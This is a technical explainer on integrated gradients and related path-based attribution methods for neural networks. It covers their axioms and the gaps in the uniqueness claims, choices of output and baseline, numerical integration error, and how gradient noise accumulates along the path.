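# Integrated gradients and other path-based attribution methods: how noise along the path distorts explanations of deep network predictions

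## What integrated gradients computes

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. Given an image and the network's score for some class, it assigns each pixel a number, called its attribution, that represents the pixel's share of the score. An attribution map displays these numbers as an image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on networks for images, text and molecules. One of their image networks graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, from photographs of the retina. They suggested that specialists could use the maps to decide borderline cases.

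Integrated gradients is a path-based attribution method. Such methods start from a reference input, called the baseline (often a black image), and move through a continuous series of inputs, called the path, to the image being explained, adding up the network's gradients along the way. On photographs, the resulting maps often highlight pixels that seem unrelated to the predicted class. Researchers call this noise, and several have looked for its source in the path itself. Their arguments depend on what exactly integrated gradients computes and how much its mathematical guarantees leave undetermined.

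### Why the gradient alone is not enough

The network computes a function F that takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as n pixel intensities, and returns one number, such as the probability of a class. The gradient of F at x is the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when feature i alone changes slightly. In a linear model these derivatives are the coefficients, and practitioners routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what the feature contributed. Doing the same with the gradient of a deep network is a reasonable first attempt at attribution.

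It fails because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of x. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample with a single feature and a single rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard network component that returns its argument when the argument is positive and 0 otherwise:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x from the baseline x = 0 up to x = 1, then stays at 1. At an input of x = 2, the function is flat and its gradient is 0, so gradient times value assigns an attribution of 0 to the only feature, even though moving that feature from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. The flat stretch between 1 and 2 is called a saturated segment.

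Integrated gradients averages the gradient over all points between the baseline and the input, instead of using only the gradient at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance from the baseline to the input, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full increase in the output.

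### The path integral

The general construction needs a baseline x′ and a path γ from x′ to x. For each value of a progress variable α between 0 and 1, γ(α) is an input, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. When the inputs are images, every γ(α) in between is an intermediate image. The attribution of feature i along the path is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · dγᵢ/dα dα

where γᵢ is the value of feature i on the path. The term ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) is the partial derivative at the intermediate image, and dγᵢ/dα is the speed at which feature i is moving there. Their product is the rate at which the movement of feature i is changing the output at that moment, and the integral totals this rate over the journey. A feature that is standing still collects nothing, however steep the gradient.

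Integrated gradients is the special case in which the path is a straight line, γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), so that every feature has covered the same fraction of its journey at the same time. With a black baseline, the intermediate images are dimmed copies of the photograph. The speed of feature i is then the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which moves outside the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

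A pixel's attribution is its change in value from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the average gradient with respect to that pixel along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

### Five properties, and a proof of one of them

The 2017 paper justifies this formula by axioms, that is, by properties which any acceptable attribution method should have. The choice was partly defensive. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of was able to separate a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving network, or from artefacts of tampering with the image. Their main requirements are these:

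- Completeness: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This excludes gradient times input, whose total matches only for linear functions.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature has a non-zero attribution. This excludes the plain gradient, as the ReLU example shows.
- Zero for unused features: if F does not depend on a feature at all, its attribution is zero. This excludes maps that mark a pixel merely because it lies on a striking edge in the photograph.
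- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input have the same attributions. This excludes methods whose results vary with the internal wiring of a network.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes F, and the two have equal baseline values and equal final values, their attributions are equal. This excludes a path on which one of two interchangeable features runs ahead of the other.

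DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods, lack implementation invariance, so they can give different attributions to networks that compute the same function. Both pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer. To avoid the trouble with flat regions, they replace derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. The 2017 paper demonstrates the problem with two small networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). Their outputs are the same for every input, yet each of the older methods gives them different attributions at (3, 1). Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂ in both networks. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the output stays at zero until the halfway point and then has slope 1 in x₁ and −1 in x₂, so the attributions are 3 ×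 ½ and 1 × (−½). The attribution for x₂ is negative because x₂ lowers the output.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) = F(γ(α)) be the output along the path. The chain rule states that

dg/dα = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · dγᵢ/dα

We now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the integrals that define the attributions, so Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′). This derivation doesn't require a straight path, so completeness holds for every path from x′ to x.

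Networks built from ReLUs have kinks, which complicate the proof of completeness. The 2017 paper assumes only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this is too weak with the example of Cantor's staircase, which climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness when F is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and differentiable at almost every point of the particular path. The condition on the path can fail even for simple functions. The maximum of two features has no partial derivatives where the features are equal, and they are equal everywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

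### What completeness leaves open

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. For example, F(x, y) = xy rises by 1 from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1). Along the straight line between them, both features equal α, so ∂F/∂x = y = α. The attribution of x is therefore ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.5, and the attribution of y is the same.

Another path first moves x from 0 to 1, then y. While x moves, y is still 0, so ∂F/∂x = 0 and x gets an attribution of 0. When y moves, x is already 1, so ∂F/∂y = 1 and y gets an attribution of 1. Reversing the order gives 1 for x and 0 for y. All three answers satisfy completeness because the attributions sum to 1 in each.

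Lerma and Lucas illustrate every case in between by drawing the path inside the unit square, with x on the horizontal axis. For this function, the attribution of x is the area under the path and the attribution of y is the area above it, so bending the path moves credit from one feature to the other while the total stays at 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same example in their recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and conclude that such disagreements are not necessarily errors, because attribution is underdetermined without further assumptions.

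The path matters only because the two features interact. If F were a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each partial derivative would depend only on its own feature, and each attribution would equal the change in that feature's term whatever the path. An image classifier's response to one pixel depends on many others, so the path can greatly affect the attribution map.

How much room there is depends on which paths are allowed. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction along it. The 2017 paper seems to be about monotone paths only, though its formal definition omits the condition. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that completeness implies sensitivity for monotone paths, but not for paths in general. The function xy is again an example. Let the baseline be (0, 1) and the input (1, 1), so that only x differs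 and the output rises from 0 to 1. A path that lowers y to 0, then moves x to 1, and finally returns y to 1 assigns 0 to x and 1 to y, even though y has the same value at both endpoints.

### Cost sharing and the claim of uniqueness

The formula for integrated gradients is older than deep learning. Economists studying cost sharing ask how to divide the cost of a joint project, such as a water system for several towns, when each participant i has a demand xᵢ and meeting all demands together costs F(x). In a 1974 book, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory behind one method, which scales all demands up from zero in fixed proportion and charges each participant its demand times the average marginal cost of that demand along the way. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero uses the same formula, with pixel values as the demands and the network's output as the cost. Sundararajan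 and colleagues acknowledge this correspondence.

A rival rule, due to Shapley and Martin Shubik, switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages the result over all n! possible orders. The two rules can disagree sharply, as they do for F = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line x₁ is smaller than x₂, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole change of 1. Under Shapley–Shubik, the whole change goes to whichever feature moves last, and averaging over the two orders gives ½ each. The 2017 paper concedes that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". Its objections to Shapley–Shubik are mainly practical. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 features, so even a single ordering requires 10,000 calls to the network. The paper also speculates that mixtures of input and baseline may be unlike anything the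 network saw in training. Later researchers raised the same concern about the straight line.

The cost-sharing literature also seemed to offer a proof that integrated gradients is special. The first step of the 2017 argument is that path methods are the only methods with completeness, implementation invariance, zero for unused features, and linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions). This relies on a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004. The second step, for which the paper includes a proof, is that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. If a path from all zeros to all ones is not straight, then on some stretch the value of one feature, i, is higher than that of another, j. One can build a function in which i and j are interchangeable and whose output changes only on that stretch. Feature j then receives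 more credit than i, which violates symmetry.

Both steps turned out to have gaps. The gap in the symmetry argument is that the axiom applies only when the two features share a baseline value and share a final value. For every other pair of endpoints it imposes nothing, and the path may bend freely. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path with an extra curved term that vanishes exactly when the axiom applies. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a tidier one for two features with values between 0 and 1:

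γᵢ(α) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · α^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

This path preserves symmetry because features that travel the same distance move together, but features that travel different distances do not. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), for example, the second feature is already halfway to its endpoint when the first has covered only a sixteenth of its distance. For F = xy, this path gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, while the straight line gives 0.25 and 0.25. Both paths satisfy the symmetry axiom. Lerma and Lucas describe their own counterexample as artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines without some justification. That seems fair, but the case for straight lines then rests on their simplicity instead of the theorem that was supposed to justify them.

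The other step has a gap because it applies Friedman's theorem to networks that don't meet its assumptions. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when demands rise and that nobody's share of a cost is negative, but a network's output can fall as a pixel brightens, and negative attributions are common. Lundstrom and colleagues show that without those assumptions the 2017 statement is false, because paths that double back also have all of the listed properties. For example, take the function xy and a path that starts at (0, 0), goes once around the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The attributions are −1 for x and 2 for y. They sum to 1 as they should, but xy never decreases as x or y increases within the square, so no average over monotone paths could give either input a negative attribution. According to the same paper,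 the flaw also undermines two uniqueness claims that other researchers published in 2020.

Both steps can be repaired by adding axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues add non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions whenever the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. For functions with continuous derivatives, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and zero attribution for unused features are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. That class contains Shapley–Shubik as well as integrated gradients, so these axioms do not single out the straight line. To do so, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This forces the path to keep one shape for all endpoints, stretched to fit, and symmetry then makes that shape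 straight. Their theorem is that integrated gradients is the only monotone path method with both properties. They also found that a stronger version of symmetry could not replace the new axiom.

It is debatable how much this should persuade someone who works with images. Changing the units of one feature makes sense for a table that mixes temperatures with incomes, but pixels already share a unit, and people don't rescale a single pixel when they edit photographs. The symmetry axiom also has limited relevance to images, since a trained classifier is unlikely to have two input pixels that could be swapped in every image without changing the output.

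Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the same formula from other sets of axioms, one of which makes it clearer how the straight-line path divides credit. When F is a product of powers, integrated gradients splits the output among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. With a zero baseline, it attributes 100/101 of the value of x¹⁰⁰y at (2, 2) to x and 1/101 to y, whereas the Shapley value would give them half each. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and they treat each set of axioms as a description of the settings in which integrated gradients is preferable.

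Sarpong and Commey still present the straight line as singled out by the 2017 axioms, although they add that every such result holds only within a class of methods chosen in advance. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) state more directly in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that the standard axioms constrain the attribution rule but not the path, and that the straight line has no guarantee of faithfulness (how well an attribution reflects what the network actually uses).

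### What a noisy map looks like

A map can therefore have every property on the list and still be hard to read. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) open *Guided Integrated Gradients* with a photograph of a bird that a network classifies as a house finch. Their integrated gradients map for that prediction, computed from a black baseline, marks the bird but also contains substantial noise. They describe this noise more generally as spurious attributions in regions unrelated to the predicted class. Five years later, Kim and colleagues still described a characteristic speckle in these maps, with importance scattered over areas that look irrelevant to a viewer.

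Completeness does not rule out speckle, because it constrains only the sum of the attributions. If one background pixel's attribution is too high and another's is too low by the same amount, the sum is still correct. A map can therefore satisfy completeness while containing any number of these offsetting errors, of any size.

It is also not obvious from the picture alone which attributions are errors. One image in the 2017 paper shows a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, and integrated gradients marks pixels on both the insect and the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues do not treat this as a fault, since an object's setting may contribute to the prediction. The same could be true of some of the pixels around the house finch, and calling them noise assumes that the network did not use them.

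## Setting up a calculation and checking its numerical accuracy

Anyone applying integrated gradients has to choose which network output to explain, where the path starts, and how to approximate an integral that has no closed form. Each choice changes the attribution map. A poor approximation can also add speckle, so it makes sense to rule out approximation error before concluding that the speckle comes from the path.

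### Probabilities or logits

An image classifier computes a raw score z_c, called a logit, for each class c. A final layer, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Either quantity can serve as the function F. Sundararajan and colleagues explained the probability, while Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, explained the logit and worked out how the two gradients are related. If we leave out the terms for the other classes, the relation is

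∂p_c/∂xᵢ ≈ p_c(1 − p_c) · ∂z_c/∂xᵢ

The factor p_c(1 − p_c) is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. If the network becomes almost certain partway along the path, the gradients after that point contribute very little to the attribution. If the probability levels off at 0.6, the factor stays at 0.24, so the softmax does not suppress the gradients in the saturated segment.

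Logits also saturate. Miglani and colleagues found that on Inception-v3, a standard image network, the logit completed 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the path, on average. The flattening begins deep inside the network. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) compared an Inception network's internal activations for dimmed photographs with those for the originals. In the deepest Inception layer, the cosine distance between the two (zero for vectors that point the same way) was below 0.01 once the image reached 60% of its original brightness.

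Two papers from 2026 cite saturation to justify opposite choices of output. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* uses logits to avoid saturation, whereas Kim and colleagues use probabilities because saturated logits produce tiny or unstable gradients. Both reasons have some merit, since the softmax adds a flat region of its own but also suppresses gradients where the logit is already flat. When Kim and colleagues switched their method to logits, its DiffID (the insertion score minus the deletion score) fell in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.129 on average, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Insertion and deletion tests usually measure the class probability, however, so they may favour maps that explain it.

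Lerma (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, gives a theoretical argument against using logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two networks can agree on every probability and still have different logits, and therefore different attributions. This violates implementation invariance if networks count as equivalent when their probabilities match. The objection is weaker when the goal is to explain the logit itself. Logit and probability attributions measure different things, because a pixel can raise a class's probability just by lowering another class's logit. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the two kinds of attribution differ less as the number of classes grows.

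### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to almost the whole output. They say the baseline should also contain no signal. An imperceptibly altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", but attributions computed from it could contain traces of the microscope. They consider a black image and an image of pure noise both suitable, but expect black to give cleaner edges.

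With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution however strongly the network depends on it, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If a network recognises a black cat by its fur, the map will be blank where the fur is blackest. Every constant baseline has this problem with pixels of its own colour (*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, 2019). Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, note that attributions shrink gradually towards zero as pixel values approach the baseline.

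Software can set the baseline without the user noticing. In Captum, a widely used programming library, the baseline defaults to zero if the user supplies none, according to the library's guide *Integrated Gradients*. Many networks expect images with the average colour already subtracted, so for them zero is close to grey. Miglani and colleagues' zero baseline, for example, was a grey image.

Pixels that match the baseline get no attribution. The simplest fix is to average the map from a black baseline with one from a white baseline, since no pixel value matches both. A baseline of random pixel values matches the input only by chance, but the map then depends on which values are drawn, so people average the maps from several random baselines. A blurred copy of the image keeps the rough layout and removes the detail, so smooth areas, which blurring barely changes, get almost no attribution.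 The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also lists a maximum-distance baseline, in which each pixel takes the available value furthest from its value in the input.

Each of these baselines is an assumption about what a missing feature looks like, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains for image classifiers. Some fields have a natural baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather and climate models, uses the climatological mean of each variable. Photographs have no obvious equivalent. Akhtar and Jalwana propose a baseline that differs from the input by at least a set amount at every pixel but produces nearly the same network output. This is almost the opposite of the 2017 advice, and it makes the attributions sum to roughly zero.

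Expected gradients, the method of the 2019 paper, avoids choosing a single baseline by drawing many from a dataset:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))]

Here E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from the data and over α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice, each sample uses one random baseline and one random point on the line from it to the input, so 200 samples need as many gradients as 200 steps from one baseline. The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the dataset, so they explain why this image scores higher than a typical one. The estimate has random sampling error, which only halves when the number of samples quadruples.

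Kapishnikov and colleagues compared three of these options in 2021. They treated each pixel's attribution as a prediction of whether the pixel lay inside a region that people had marked, and computed the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The scores for integrated gradients with 200 steps were:

| Images | Black | Black and white | Two random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs, Inception network) | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
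| Open Images (photographs) | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Retina | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

The order on retinal images is the reverse of the order on ordinary photographs, possibly because retinal images usually show a bright disc on a black surround. A black baseline gives that surround exactly zero attribution, which helps if the marked regions all lie within the disc. The gains on ordinary photographs are hard to attribute to the baselines alone, because the second and third columns average two maps and the first uses only one. Agreement with human markings doesn't establish that the network used the marked pixels.

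A black image is still the default baseline. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) use it with 200 steps in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* and call this standard practice. They also tried twelve other baselines with their own method on two networks. Other constant images gave results close to those from the black image, while other kinds of baseline gave results that differed more.

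### Adding up the gradients

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps. The 2017 paper uses the right-endpoint rule, which takes the gradient at the end of each of m equal intervals:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

The midpoint rule instead takes the gradient in the middle of each interval. Completeness gives a way to check the result, because the attributions should sum to F(x) − F(x′) and any gap comes from the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of this difference, and they advise adding steps if the gap is larger.

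An invented example makes the size of the error concrete. Suppose the output along the path is

g(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(α − 0.1)))

This sigmoid climbs steeply around α = 0.1, like the output of a network that detects the object once the image reaches a tenth of its full brightness. The true change, g(1) − g(0), is 0.993. The slope peaks at 12.5 when α = 0.1 and falls to 0.33 by α = 0.2.

With ten right-endpoint steps, the first sample lands exactly on the peak. It contributes 12.5 × 0.1 = 1.25, and the remaining nine add 0.03, for a total of 1.28. With ten midpoint steps, the first two samples fall at 0.05 and 0.15, on either side of the peak, where the slope is only 3.5. The total is 0.70. One sum is 29% too high and the other 29% too low, although both use ten gradients of the same function. More steps close the gap:

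| Steps | Right endpoint | Midpoint | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.283 | 0.704 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.993 |
| 40 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| 80 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The right-endpoint sum is more accurate at 20 steps than at 40 or 80 because errors of opposite sign happen to cancel at 20. A small gap at a single step count can therefore be luck, and it is safer to double the steps and see whether the result holds. *GNN-VIEW* does this for whole attribution maps by measuring the correlation between those from m steps and those from 2m.

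### Errors that the check misses

The completeness check tests only the total attribution. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness gap equals the error in integrating the sum of all features' contributions.

A function of two pixels shows how completely the errors of individual pixels can cancel. Let s be the slope of the sigmoid above, and let

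F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂) · s((x₁ + x₂)/2)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the straight line both pixels equal α, so the second term vanishes and the output is simply α. The gradient is ½ + s(α) for the first pixel and ½ − s(α) for the second. Integrating exactly gives attributions of 1.493 and −0.493. Ten right-endpoint steps give 1.783 and −0.783. Each attribution is wrong by 0.29, yet they sum to exactly 1 and the check reports no error.

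Swain and Singhi (2024) point out in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that the gap is a lower bound on the true error, defined as the sum of the absolute errors across all features. A large gap therefore shows that something is wrong, usually too few steps, but a small gap is weaker evidence that the map is accurate. They still find the measure useful, arguing that very inaccurate maps will have large gaps on average.

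Experiments suggest that the completeness error can be small before the ranking of contributions has settled. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the same kind of integral to routes through a network instead of pixels, and tests it on 1,012 images with a black baseline. The completeness error was below 1% of the output change even at the lowest step counts. The list of top-ranked routes took more steps to settle, and by 64 steps its overlap with the 512-step list was above 0.9 on the vast majority of images. The 8-step results exclude 179 images for which every contribution was exactly zero.

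For some variants of the method, the gap does not show whether the calculation used enough steps. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) discusses versions that multiply the gradient at each point of the path by a weight g(α). Their attributions sum to the integral of g(α) times the slope of the output along the path, which generally differs from F(x) − F(x′), so adding steps will not close the gap. *IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes a language model's predictions to its layers, credits each step with the change in F from the start of the step to its end. These changes add up to the total change at any step count, so completeness holds by construction, even when the steps are too coarse.

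An attribution map can be noisy even when the integral is computed exactly. *IDGI* (2023) distinguishes numerical error, which shrinks with more steps, from noise that the gradients introduce at each step. Kapishnikov and colleagues used 200 steps and still had enough noise to motivate a new method. A user can largely eliminate the speckle caused by poor summation, but this doesn't show where the remaining speckle comes from.

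### How many steps people use

Studies of image classifiers often use 200 steps, as Miglani and colleagues (2020) and Myana and colleagues (2026) did. Software tends to start with fewer steps. Captum defaults to 50, and the usage example for Seldon's Alibi library also uses 50.

Whether 50 steps are enough depends on the network. Swain and Singhi measured the completeness gap on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. The gap averaged 71% of the output change with 16 evenly spaced steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128, which is still above the 5% target. By contrast, the 2026 study of network routes had errors below 1% with far fewer steps.

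Language models often need more steps. The 2017 paper used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500, and chose 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) varies the count within a single model, using 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. The final calculation used 73,216 gradients, 28% of what 2,048 points for every baseline would have required. Nobody ran that larger calculation, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

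Using fewer steps makes the calculation faster, which matters in a visual tool such as *GNN-VIEW*. *GNN-VIEW* compares 4 steps with 64, and at 4 steps the completeness gap still varied significantly.

### Placing the steps better

A better rule can reduce the number of steps needed when the gradient varies smoothly. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* uses left endpoints for simplicity, but notes that the midpoint rule needs the same number of gradients and that its error, for smooth functions, shrinks with the square of the step size. Captum and Alibi use Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which uses unevenly spaced, weighted points so that m points integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. Polynomials approximate sudden jumps poorly, however. In the sigmoid example, ten Gauss–Legendre points give 0.78, only a little better than the midpoint rule, while twenty give 0.986.

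Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, instead chooses the sample points to suit the network. For a left-endpoint sum, the error over one interval is roughly half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the interval's length. RiemannOpt estimates that rate from 200 images, chooses the points that minimise the total error, and reuses them for every other image. For integrated gradients on Inception-v3, the gradient changed fastest at around α = 0.1, where the dimmed image becomes recognisable to the network, so RiemannOpt places the points closer together there. The completeness gap fell from 71% to 40% at 16 steps and from 17% to 12% at 64, but barely changed at 128.

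Swain and Singhi also report that insertion scores improved by up to 20% across the methods they tested, though they acknowledge that these scores do not measure numerical accuracy. However, *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) reports that spacing steps unevenly, with more samples where the output is changing, makes only a minor difference to ordinary integrated gradients. The two findings are compatible if uneven spacing helps mainly when there are few steps. A user taking 200 steps probably gains little from it.

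An exact calculation is possible for networks made entirely of piecewise linear parts. Swain and Singhi describe a 2019 method by Sotoudeh and Thakur that does this using about 14,000 gradients per image for large models. The method does not work for networks with attention or certain normalisation layers, which rules out most current image models.

### From three colour channels to one map

A colour photograph has three attributions per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Adding them gives a single signed number and preserves completeness. Taking absolute values before adding shows the strength of the attributions but loses their sign. A pixel with channel attributions of 0.03, −0.03 and 0.01 gets 0.01 under the first rule and 0.07 under the second. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* uses both, depending on the display. Absolute values can make the same attributions look noisier,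 because positive and negative errors within a pixel no longer cancel. The completeness check has to come before taking absolute values, clipping or rescaling, because these steps can change the total.

The main finding can also depend on the sign of the attributions. For the retinal images, Sundararajan and colleagues summed the attributions across the colour channels and overlaid the result on a grey copy of the photograph, with positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. The edges of the lesions were positive and the interiors negative, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Plotting absolute values would have made the edges and interiors look alike.

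## Finding where noise builds up along the path

Taking enough steps removes the numerical error from an attribution map, so any remaining noise has to come from the gradients themselves. In 2021, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for its source by comparing the gradient at each intermediate image with how fast the output was changing there.

### Gradients along the path and across it

On a straight-line path, every intermediate image moves in the same direction, d = x − x′. If g is the gradient at some point on the path, the output there changes at the rate

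dF/dα = Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ

Only the part of g that points along d affects this sum. We can therefore split the gradient into two vectors, g = a + c, where

a = (Σⱼ gⱼdⱼ / Σⱼ dⱼ²) · d  and  c = g − a

The along-path part, a, accounts for the entire change in the output. The across-path part, c, is at right angles to the path, so Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ = 0 and it has no effect on the output. Integrated gradients multiplies each partial derivative by that feature's own dᵢ, so c still adds cᵢdᵢ to the running attribution of feature i at every point on the path. These amounts sum to zero across features, so the completeness check doesn't detect them.

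A large across-path part of the gradient is not in itself an error, as a linear model shows. Let F = 3x₁ − 2x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The gradient is (3, −2) everywhere. Its along-path part is (0.5, 0.5), and its across-path part is (2.5, −2.5), which is five times as long. The attributions, 3 and −2, are exactly right, since the first feature raises the output by 3 and the second lowers it by 2.

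Keeping only the along-path part would give each feature 0.5. In general, it would divide the change in output in proportion to dᵢ². With a black baseline, each pixel would then get credit in proportion to its squared brightness, whatever the network had learned. The across-path part contains all the information about how the network uses equally bright pixels differently. Any noise in that part is mixed with the information that the user wants.

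### A large gradient while the output barely changes

Kapishnikov and colleagues plotted both quantities for one photograph, with a black baseline. From α = 0.3 to α = 1.0, the rate of change of the output was close to zero, but the gradient remained large. They report that the norm of the partial derivatives (the square root of the sum of their squares) was an order of magnitude higher than the magnitude of the derivative along the path. The gradient was therefore almost perpendicular to the path for the last 70% of its length, and individual pixels kept accumulating attributions while the output hardly changed.

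Their explanation is that any image on the path has other images very close to it with much lower or much higher scores. The output therefore changes steeply to the side even where it is level along the path, much as a footpath can run level across a steep hillside.

A gradient that lies mostly across the path is not very surprising, because even a gradient unrelated to the path would lie almost entirely across it. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and in a space with that many dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/388 of its length along any given line.

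The measurement also doesn't establish that the extra attributions are wrong. If F = 3x₁ − 3x₂, the output stays at zero along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), yet the correct attributions are 3 and −3. A network's score could likewise level off because real evidence for one class cancels real evidence for another. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe the affected pixels as spurious and not contributing to the output, but the two curves alone can't distinguish that case from real contributions that cancel out.

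### Why adding steps does not remove the noise

One might expect errors at different points on the path to cancel. Whether they do depends on how strongly they are correlated. Suppose the error in one pixel's gradient has variance s² at each of m steps, and the errors at any two steps have correlation r. The variance of their sum has m terms of size s² and m(m − 1) terms of size rs². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the mean:

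s² · [(1 − r)/m + r]

The first term shrinks as the number of steps grows, but the second does not. With s = 1, the standard deviation of the mean is:

| Steps | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

When the correlation r is 0.3, increasing the number of steps from 50 to 2,000 barely reduces the error. Even when r is only 0.05, the error at 200 steps is more than three times what it would be with no correlation.

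Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients along the path tend to be correlated. For their house finch photograph, they computed the cosine similarity of the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with the gradients at all the other steps. They conclude that gradients pointing in irrelevant directions do not always cancel over the whole path. The value of 0.3 in the table is only an illustration, because their plots show the similarity between whole gradients rather than the correlation between errors.

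The distinction matters because gradients can also be similar without sharing any error. In a linear model, the gradient is the same at every point, so the cosine similarity is always 1 even though there is no error. Estimating r itself would require knowing the correct gradient and subtracting it. The plots support the more limited claim that integration preserves whatever the gradients have in common, whether signal or noise.

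The formula also assumes the same correlation between every pair of steps, but neighbouring points probably have more similar gradients than distant ones. Extra steps then add little new information because they fall between existing ones, and the sum converges to the exact integral, which still includes the noise.

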